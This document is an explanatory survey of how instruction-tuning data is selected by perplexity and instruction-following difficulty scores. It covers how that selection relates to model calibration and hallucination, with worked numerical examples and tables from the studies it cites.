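# Selecting instruction-tuning data by perplexity and difficulty scores, and what it does to calibration and hallucination

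## Instruction tuning, perplexity, calibration and hallucination

A pretrained language model, or base model, has learned to continue text. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning that turns it into a model that answers requests. Each training example pairs an instruction, such as a question about cooking an omelette, with a response written by a person or another model. Training adjusts the weights to make the response more probable given the instruction. Developers often score every example in an instruction dataset first, usually with probabilities from a language model, and then train on only a small part of the dataset.

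### From 52,002 examples to 1,000

The practice grew out of two results from 2023. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had generated from 175 human-written seed examples. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, give the dataset's size as 52,002 pairs. Generating it cost less than 500 dollars, and the first training run cost less than 100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team also noted that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital is Dodoma.

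Two months later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote 200. Crowd workers tended to prefer the tuned model's answers to those of an Alpaca model of the same size, which had trained on 52 times as many examples. Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with users. Their smaller tests with a 7-billion-parameter model also supported this. Training on up to 16 times more Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers, while filtering 2,000 examples for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

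Most of this evidence is about which answer a judge prefers, and the preferred answer can be wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On mathematics questions, the LIMA-style model gave a significant number of wrong answers, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its responses more often. A selection method that wins such comparisons may therefore leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it.

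Curating 1,000 examples by hand is slow, as Zhou and colleagues conceded. Researchers turned to automatic filters that pick examples from an existing dataset, and many of these filters use perplexity.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Take an instruction *x* and a response *y* of *N* tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the response:

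$$L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, define it for instruction data in just this way:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\big(L(y \mid x)\big)$$

The instruction affects the probabilities, but its own tokens do not enter the average.

Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of Tanzania and the response is "It is Dodoma", counted as three tokens. Suppose also that the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.8 and "Dodoma" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 3.912. Their average, the loss, is 1.609, and the perplexity is 5. A model that chose uniformly among five tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

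About four fifths of that loss comes from the one token that carries the fact. If the probabilities are swapped, so that "It" has probability 0.02 (most of the probability was on other openings) and "Dodoma" has 0.5, the perplexity is again 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a response is, but it doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar fact from unfamiliar wording, and much of the later argument about selection scores depends on this limitation. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score, an attempt to refine perplexity, divides the perplexity of the response given the instruction by its perplexity without the instruction.

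Low perplexity does not guarantee quality either. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues tracked perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples. Perplexity rose during training, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers rose too, so the researchers chose among the checkpoints by hand.

### Confidence and calibration

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three common ways. For a multiple-choice question, they use the probability of the chosen option, such as the letter B. For a long answer, they average over its tokens, using either the mean log-probability or the length-normalised probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the latter as the probability of the whole sequence raised to the power 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens. The length-normalised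 probability is one divided by the perplexity, so "It is Dodoma" in the example above would have a confidence of 0.2. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is, and it might reply 80%.

The link between perplexity and confidence matters for data selection. The perplexity a filter computes before training, on a response someone else wrote, is nearly the same measure as the confidence an evaluator computes after training, on the model's own answer.

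The forms can disagree, and each needs careful interpretation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% after tuning, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The base model's average confidence was 33 points below its accuracy and the tuned model's was 8 points above, so these averages alone do not show that calibration got worse. Prompt format also affects confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers, either as the model's own turn or as the user's. Confidence on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" was 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own.

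A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

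As an example, suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives six answers with confidence 0.95, and four are right, so its accuracy is 0.667 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.283. It gives the other four with confidence 0.65, and two are right, so the gap is 0.15. Weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.283 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.23. The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins.

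ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and it can be zero even when a model's confidence is uninformative. If all ten answers above had confidence 0.60, equal to their overall accuracy, ECE would be zero, but the confidence scores would not help anyone spot the wrong answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (8 + 6)/24, or 0.58. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence lowers the ECE from 0.23 to 0.07 but leaves the AUROC at 0.58, because the order doesn't change. If a study reports only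 one of these measures, readers can't tell how the other changed.

Long answers are harder to assess because they are seldom entirely right or wrong. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) used a ranking measure instead, the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks how well confidence orders answers by quality. The study covered translation, question answering and mathematics, with six models and twelve ways of computing confidence. Supervised fine-tuning had no consistent direction of effect, making the ordering worse in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104. The paper calls this calibration, though a ranking measure is closer to AUROC than to ECE.

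### Measuring hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the given source does not support. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the word more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or input, and treats falsehood as a separate problem of factuality. Under this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has not hallucinated. The most common tests in work on data selection check statements against an outside reference, so they measure hallucination in the broader sense.

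FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the factual precision of short biographies that a model writes about named people. Annotators or a second model break each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and check every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of supported facts in each biography, averaged over the people the model agreed to write about. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and scores dropped sharply for rarer people. The score leaves out refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests. It also doesn't measure recall, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than a full one.

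LongFact applies the same idea to requests for detailed descriptions of objects or concepts, with answers that often run past a thousand tokens. Si and colleagues report the percentage of supported facts, while *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1@100, which combines precision with a recall term that reaches its maximum at 100 supported facts. An answer with 40 supported facts out of 50 scores 80% on the first metric but 53% on the second, because its recall is only 40%. Results from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same metric.

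Closed-book question answering is a simpler test, in which a model answers short factual questions from memory, without search or documents, and a grader compares each answer with a reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 such questions, for example which university gave David Hibbett a bachelor's degree, and grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category distinguishes a model that declines to answer from one that makes up an answer. The strongest models now score too high on older sets such as TriviaQA for the results to distinguish them, but these sets are still useful in experiments on smaller models.

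### More errors, better calibration

Error rates and calibration can move in opposite directions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, with the same plain prompt for both. They computed ECE over the probabilities of all four options. Three of their six models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
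|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 |

Every base model made more mistakes than its tuned version but was better calibrated. This is possible because calibration depends on whether confidence was suitably low where the errors fell, not on how many errors there were. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right at a confidence of 0.60 has an ECE of zero, while one that gets 70 right at a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of 0.25. The tuned versions of such models have usually gone through reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning, so the table does not show how much of the loss of calibration came from instruction data.

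*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a well-calibrated base model will still produce falsehoods. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Such a model can reflect its uncertainty by spreading probability over many dates and still give a wrong date when it has to produce one. The paper adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so later training tends to reward a confident guess.

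Selecting training examples by a score may also change a model's confidence and its errors. Si and colleagues build on earlier findings that training on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that training on examples that agreed with what a model already knew made it overconfident, while new knowledge kept its confidence closer to its accuracy. If both findings hold, a filter that favours improbable responses could lead a model to make more false statements but improve its calibration, and a filter that favours probable ones could do the reverse. That depends on whether perplexity and IFD sort examples by familiarity. The two versions of "It is Dodoma", which have the same score for different reasons, suggest that they may do so only loosely.

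## The instruction-following difficulty score and self-guided selection

*From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score to find the most useful examples in a large instruction dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues call their method self-guided because it relies on the target model's own probabilities. It requires neither human curation nor ChatGPT grades for every example, which another filter of the time used.

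### The method step by step

1. Run every instruction through the base model and average the model's last-layer activations into one vector per instruction.
2. Group the vectors into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together, and draw 10 examples from each cluster.
3. Train the base model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch, which is a single pass through them.
4. With this briefly trained model, compute the loss of every response in the dataset twice, once with its instruction and once without. The IFD score is the loss with the instruction divided by the loss without it.
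5. Discard the examples that score above 1, and keep the highest-scoring part of the rest, such as the top 5% of the dataset.
6. Go back to the original base model and train it on the kept examples, for three epochs in the 2023 experiments.

The briefly trained model is used only for scoring. Training it first makes the loss in step 4 meaningful, since an untuned base model may give a good response a low probability just because it doesn't yet treat the instruction as a request.

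In the notation used earlier, the score is

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{loss}}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}, \qquad L(y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

A score of 0.3 means the instruction removes 70% of the loss, and a score of 0.95 means it removes only 5%. Most scores fall below 1 because extra context normally makes text easier to predict. A score above 1 means the instruction made the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the two don't belong together.

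The cut at 1 may remove very little. Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, applied the method to about 17.85 million translation pairs. They discarded pairs scoring 1 or more and kept the top tenth of the remainder, which left 1,751,962 pairs. These figures imply that the cut removed only about 2% of the data, and that ranking the remaining pairs determined nearly all of the selection.

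### Why the score divides by the loss of the answer alone

Li and colleagues reject the simpler filter of keeping the responses with the highest loss given the instruction, because a response can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to the instruction. A poem, for instance, is hard to predict whatever the request was. They argue that the plain loss was a reasonable measure of difficulty when models had to learn both knowledge and the task during fine-tuning. Like Zhou and colleagues in their superficial alignment hypothesis, they assume that current models already have their knowledge from pretraining, so the score should measure only the skill of following instructions.

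In the Tanzanian example, "It is Dodoma" had a loss of 1.609 with the instruction. Suppose that without the instruction the model gives "It" a probability of 0.1, "is" 0.5 and "Dodoma" 0.0001. The loss is then 4.07, and the IFD score is 1.609/4.07, or 0.40. The instruction removes 60% of the loss, so the example counts as fairly easy, although the model still gives the right capital only a 2% chance. The division corrects for the rarity of the name, but a low score doesn't show that the model had learned the fact.

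### Two formulas with the same name

A year later, in *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues described IFD as a comparison of "losses or perplexities" and defined it with perplexities:

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = \exp\big(L(y \mid x) - L(y)\big)$$

Both versions are below 1 exactly when the instruction lowers the loss, so they discard the same examples. But they rank the remaining examples differently, because the original ratio of losses depends on the share of the loss that the instruction removes, while the later ratio of perplexities depends on the absolute amount. For example, a response with a loss of 1.2 given the instruction and 2.0 without it has the same ratio of losses, 0.6, as a response with losses of 0.3 and 0.5. The ratio of perplexities is exp(−0.8), or 0.45, for the first response and exp(−0.2), or 0.82, for the second.

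The difference also shows up in real data. Li and colleagues printed the two losses for five Alpaca examples, two that their method favours and three that it rejects. The last two columns below follow from those losses. (For the poem, the paper prints a score of 0.928, which its own losses don't give.)

| Response | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
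|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the coronavirus (favoured) | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Poem about an unseen force (favoured) | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Summary of a talk about car maintenance (rejected) | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| One-word label, "Frustration" (rejected) | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* (rejected) | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

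The quotation from Jane Austen has the lowest score of the five under the original loss formula but the second highest under the later perplexity formula, where it overtakes the poem. The model has almost certainly memorised this sentence, so its loss is low even without the instruction, and the instruction can reduce it only slightly. Since a loss can't fall below zero, the ratio of perplexities can't fall below exp(−*L*(*y*)), a floor that the ratio of losses doesn't have. For this quotation the floor is 0.61, so even a very helpful instruction couldn't make it look easy. Selecting high scores by the perplexity formula therefore favours text that the model can already predict without the instruction.

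Both versions are still in use. Chay-intr and colleagues divide losses, as do Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Quality over Quantity*, which selects training data for Verilog, a language for designing chips. Most of the variants described below start from the ratio of perplexities. Papers usually call either version "IFD" and cite the same 2023 source, but a result for one formula doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

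### The link to mutual information

The perplexity version has a simple interpretation. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), as *PMIScore* (2026) defines it, measures how much more likely two things are to occur together than if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the perplexity ratio gives

$$-\log \mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}}(x,y) = L(y) - L(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{PMI}(x;y)$$

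where the model's probabilities stand in for the true ones. In the numerical example, the instruction gives 0.8 units of information per token about the first response and 0.2 about the second. A high IFD score therefore means that the instruction gives little information about each token of the response. Difficulty-based selection keeps the pairs in which the response depends least on the instruction, as long as it depends on it a little.

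A related result helps to interpret scores above 1. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) uses the same log-probability gap to measure how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it. If the model itself writes the answer, the expected total gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. The same identity holds with an instruction in place of the reasoning. A model's own responses can therefore score above 1 by chance but not on average. If many responses in a dataset score above 1, this suggests that they are unlike what the scoring model would have written.

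### What the 2023 experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using the Alpaca and WizardLM datasets. WizardLM contains instructions that ChatGPT rewrote to be more complex, and it had 63,655 examples after cleaning. GPT-4 rated pairs of answers to about 1,000 test instructions, with each pair presented in both orders because judges tend to favour a position. The model trained on the selected 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, beat the official Alpaca model, which was trained on the full dataset. The model trained on the selected 10% of WizardLM beat one that the team trained on the full set.

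Three people also compared answers to 100 of the instructions, and the majority decided each result. The 5% Alpaca model won 49 times, tied 25 times and lost 26 times against the full-data model. For WizardLM, the result was 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, a difference that chance could easily produce. Results were similar on AlpacaEval, which automatically compares a model's answers with those from text-davinci-003. The win rate rose from 26.5% to 34.7% with the selected Alpaca data but fell slightly, from 62.0% to 61.4%, with the selected WizardLM data. The method needed 40% of the data to match the official WizardLM model, which had trained on longer inputs.

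The method thus helped more on Alpaca, the dataset with weaker responses. Even there, the model trained on selected data did no better at mathematics than the model trained on the full dataset, and mostly did worse at writing code. The team suspected that a 7-billion-parameter model needs more examples of these tasks than a small selection contains.

To test whether the score itself was responsible, the team trained four other models, each on 5% of Alpaca selected by a different method. The human judges compared each model with the high-IFD model. The last column is the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

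| How the 5% was chosen | High-IFD model wins | Ties | High-IFD model loses | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High IFD | – | – | – | 52.06 |
| Random | 58 | 23 | 19 | 50.61 |
| Diverse (spread over clusters) | 61 | 21 | 18 | 49.48 |
| Low IFD | 87 | 8 | 5 | 50.77 |
| High loss given the instruction | 76 | 15 | 9 | 47.51 |

The last row is the best evidence for the division. High-loss selection uses the same numerator as IFD, but it produced a much weaker model and the lowest benchmark average. The low-IFD row is harder to interpret because people almost always preferred the high-IFD model's answers, yet the low-IFD model scored slightly above the random one on the benchmarks. Low-IFD data seems to have harmed the model's written answers more than its ability to choose correct options. Results on individual benchmarks were also more mixed than the averages suggest, since the 5%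 model scored below the full Alpaca model on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two tests related to knowledge and truthfulness.

The warm-up helped but was not essential. The team repeated the scoring after training on 0, 100, 300 or 500 examples. The final models were weakest without any warm-up, though the one trained on the top 10% still beat full Alpaca. Warming up on 100 examples helped only slightly, 300 helped distinctly more, and 500 did no better than 300. The choice of warm-up examples mattered less. The team measured results with a winning score, calculated as wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, plus 1, so a score of 1 means parity with full Alpaca. Models trained on the top 10% scored 1.097 after a warm-up on clustered examples and 1.047 after one on random examples. At 15%, the random warm-up scored higher, 1.077 to 1.064.

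Training the scoring model too much makes its scores less useful for selecting data. When Li and colleagues computed the scores with the fully trained Alpaca model, the models trained on the selected data only matched full Alpaca, with winning scores from 0.968 to 1.005. They attribute this to the difference between a fully trained model and the base model that will learn from the data. The Alpaca model had also already trained on every response it scored, so its losses may have reflected what it had just learned.

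In experiments with LLaMA 2, the team skipped the warm-up and scored examples using the base model with a suitable prompt. *Superfiltering* also skipped the warm-up and scored with GPT-2, a much smaller model. Others still use a warm-up. Shen and colleagues draw 10 examples from each of 100 clusters for it, and Chay-intr and colleagues train briefly on 40,683 examples of medium perplexity.

### What high- and low-scoring examples contain

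To see what the score selects, Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from the Alpaca instructions with the top and bottom 5% of scores. In the top 5%, the most common requests were to write a story (119 examples), generate a story (98), generate a list (66), explain a concept (48) and create a story (44). In the bottom 5%, the most common were to rewrite (155), edit (89), change (37), classify (36) or convert (27) a sentence.

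ChatGPT rated 100 instructions with high IFD scores and 100 with low scores. It rated the high-scoring ones higher for scope, complexity, depth and required knowledge, and lower for clarity and simplicity. The paper concludes that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding.

A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that the score may measure how open-ended a task is, which is related to difficulty but not the same. An instruction to correct the spelling of a sentence contains nearly every word of the response, so including it reduces the loss on the response almost to zero. When the instruction is to write a story about a journey in space, thousands of different stories would fit, so the instruction does little to help predict the one in the dataset. A hard arithmetic problem with a short, fully determined answer could get a low score.

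Factual examples appear at both ends of the score range. The bottom 5% includes short answers to questions about the three primary colours, the main mountain ranges of the United States and the force of gravity on a one-kilogram mass. The top 5% includes a paragraph on the sinking of the Titanic, an account of carbohydrates and health, and an overview of the components of Java. These responses contain many more facts, but they are also longer. In a long response, the model can predict much of what follows from the text already written, so the instruction helps less per token on average and the score moves towards 1.

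One comparison suggests that length accounts for much of the score's usefulness. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) compared IFD with a rule that keeps the longest responses, using each to select 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with responses from GPT-4. Across eight benchmarks, a Llama model averaged 46.9 with IFD and 46.8 with the longest responses, and a Qwen model averaged 56.8 and 56.9, respectively.

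High-scoring examples also tend to be similar to each other. When Li and colleagues plotted the Alpaca instructions by similarity, the top and bottom 5% fell in clearly separate regions. They thought this challenged the belief that good training data should cover the whole range. Shen and colleagues treat this concentration as a defect. In their Verilog dataset, the top 20% by IFD included no examples from 22 of 100 clusters of design patterns. They therefore gave each cluster a quota in proportion to its size and used IFD only to rank examples within it. Together with other changes, including a test that the code worked, this raised the average share of problems solved at the first attempt from 35.9% to 38.7% for one model and from 43.5% to 44.1% for another.

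### Later variants of the score

*T-SHIRT* addresses the averaging over tokens. Fu and colleagues write the perplexity ratio in terms of Δ, the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of each token:

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta_j\Big), \qquad \Delta_j = \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid y_{<j})$$

Here *y*<sub>&lt;*j*</sub> stands for the tokens before token *j*. If every Δ were 0.01, the score would be 0.99, close to the maximum, even though each token would barely depend on the instruction. Such tokens are common. After "famous scientist" and "Albert", a model predicts "Einstein" whatever the instruction was. In Alpaca-GPT-4, between 22% and 28% of response tokens had a Δ within 0.01 of zero, depending on the scoring model.

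Their selective version ranks all tokens in the dataset by the absolute size of Δ and averages over only the top 50% or 75%. If the instruction raises the log-probability of one token in a ten-token response by 2 and leaves the other nine unchanged, the ordinary score is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. Counting only the token that changed gives exp(−2), or 0.14. The example no longer looks difficult, because its high score came from the nine tokens the instruction didn't affect.

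Fu and colleagues also found the score unstable. In a request for the average of four integers, replacing "average" with "mean" made the score drop sharply. To favour stable examples, they add random noise to each example's numerical representation 30 times and rescore it each time. They keep the examples with the highest average scores, twice as many as they need, and then discard the half whose scores vary most. The full method raised the eight-benchmark average from 46.9 to 47.7 for Llama and from 56.8 to 57.6 for Qwen. These gains are small given the objections that motivated the method, which suggests that uninformative tokens were not the main limit on IFD's performance.

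Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, raise a more serious problem for machine-written data. A response can be improbable because the task is hard or because the model that wrote it hallucinated, and IFD can't distinguish the two. They instead measure how much the answer helps to predict the question. Mutual information is symmetric in theory, but a language model's estimates of it are not, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.252. An answer that helps little suggests a mismatched pair, while one that helps a great deal often just repeats the question. Their final method keeps examples whose question and answer match more closely when scored by a strong model than by a weak one.

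One experiment trained models on 25% of a noisy set of coding examples. The model trained on IFD-selected data solved 72.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 73.8% for random selection and 77.4% for the reversed method. IFD also did worse than random selection on the other three coding tests. High IFD scores seem to be a poor guide for selecting data when a dataset contains many bad responses, because these also get high scores.

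Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, ask whether a difficult example teaches a model anything about other examples. Their method relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They place a candidate in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how far it lowers the IFD scores of related, challenging examples. Improvements on less similar examples get more weight, and candidates that closely resemble ones already chosen are skipped.

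The two criteria select very different data. On Alpaca-GPT-4, the top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by influence, before weighting, shared 10.1% of their examples, about what chance would produce. On WizardLM, the overlap was 14.4%. Across the full datasets, the rank correlations were modestly positive, at 0.39 and 0.26 respectively, although the paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative.

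Despite the small overlap, the resulting models performed similarly. With 10% of the data, Han and Huang's method beat IFD in three of four pairings of model and dataset, for example with winning scores of 1.215 and 1.198 against the full-data model. IFD won the fourth, 1.186 to 1.169. Removing either of the two steps that keep the data varied dropped their method below plain IFD in all four pairings. Much of its advantage may come from variety, which the IFD baseline did not control for.

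Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, object to scoring against a single reference response. Many instructions have several good answers, so a high loss may reflect a difference in tone or format and not a gap in the model's ability. Their method ignores the reference when scoring. The model writes five answers to each instruction at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, and the researchers turn each answer into a vector of length 1. They then compute two quantities:

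$$D = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_k \gamma_k}$$

Here μ is the mean of the five vectors, so *D* grows as the answers spread apart. Each γ is the amount of variation along one direction, and γ<sub>1</sub> is the largest, so *I* is high when the answers differ in several directions. The final score is 0.6*D* + 0.4*I*, and the method picks the highest-scoring instructions within each of 1,000 clusters.

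A Llama model trained on 10,000 examples that the method selected from Alpaca-GPT-4 averaged 50.9 on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, against 48.9 with IFD and 46.1 with random selection. Compared with *Superfiltering*, the method chose more mathematics, more questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and less writing, including fewer of the stories that fill the top of the IFD ranking.

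The gain depends heavily on the settings. Using *D* or *I* alone lowered the average to about 43.8, below random selection, and doubling the number of clusters lowered it to 45.9. Li, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that answers may diverge because an instruction is ambiguous. Because the score ignores the reference response, it cannot detect a false one, and the model still trains on that response.

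## Perplexity filters, small scoring models and the comparison with random selection

The simplest filters skip IFD's division and use only the perplexity of each response given its instruction. They rank the dataset by perplexity and keep the lowest, middle or highest band.

### Which band to keep

Perplexity filters come from the pruning of pretraining data, in which a reference model scores web text and developers train on only part of it. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) credit the selection of mid-perplexity examples to a pruning study by Marion and colleagues (2023), and the selection of the highest-perplexity examples to one by Ankner and colleagues (2024), which used small reference models.

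Selecting the highest band makes sense if harder examples teach a model more. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, included high perplexity among five difficulty scores, mostly to test that intuition. The argument for the middle band is that both extremes waste training. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, apply this reasoning to a related measure, the change in a response's loss after a short round of tuning. They discard the top and bottom tenth because they think one end holds near-duplicates that the model can learn little from and the other holds text it can't interpret. Selecting the lowest band keeps responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Su and colleagues tested this as a baseline. The methods in the next section, which choose among several responses to one instruction, also favor such responses.

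Filters that keep the same perplexity band can still differ in procedure. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the middle band as the 30th to 60th percentile. Yin and Rush compute perplexity with a model they first tuned on a few examples of the target task, whereas *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the original base model. Yin and Rush also change the band by task, taking the middle for MMLU and the highest for BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks.

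Su and colleagues compared all three bands. They drew 1,000 examples from a pool of 10,000 mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-7B, and 1,000 from a pool of 10,000 Alpaca examples for Llama 3 8B. The mathematics column averages five benchmarks, and the other two columns give win rates in automatic comparisons of chat answers.

| Training data | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
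| All 10,000 examples | 27.05 | 8.15 | 1.70 |
| Lowest perplexity | 27.04 | 9.20 | 2.12 |
| Middle | 25.65 | 7.25 | 2.51 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.83 | 9.72 | 1.54 |

In mathematics, training on the lowest-perplexity band matched training on the full pool with a tenth of the data, and results got worse as perplexity rose. The ranking of the bands differed between the two chat benchmarks. A developer who picks a band therefore needs to check the choice on their own task, which adds to the work the method requires.

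### Scoring with a much smaller model

Running a 7-billion-parameter model over a whole dataset is slow, so in *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues tried using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, instead. They computed IFD scores with GPT-2, kept the examples with the highest scores below 1, and trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 on those examples. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with LLaMA 2 7B.

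The method depends on small and large models ranking examples alike. To check this, the team computed Spearman's rank correlation between each small model's ranking and LLaMA 2 7B's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also reported how much the two models' top selections by IFD overlapped. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Scoring model | Correlation, perplexity | Correlation, IFD | Overlap, top 5% | Overlap, top 15% |
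|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Alpaca | GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.846 | 0.802 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.730 | 0.788 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| WizardLM | GPT-2 (124M) | 0.763 | 0.802 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues regard the overlap as substantial, and it is well above chance, since two random draws of 5% would share 5% of their examples on average. If the overlap is the share of one selection that also appears in the other, about 730 of the 2,600 Alpaca examples selected with GPT-2 were also selected with LLaMA 2, the target model, against 130 expected by chance. The other 1,870, most of the GPT-2 selection, were not.

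A correlation of 0.679 is compatible with this because the correlation covers the whole dataset, including easy contrasts such as a spelling correction against a short story. Selection depends on the finer order near the top, where the models' rankings agree less. A higher correlation can even accompany a smaller overlap. On Alpaca-GPT-4, GPT-2 XL's IFD scores correlated more strongly with LLaMA 2's than the smallest GPT-2's did, but its top 5% overlapped less with LLaMA 2's.

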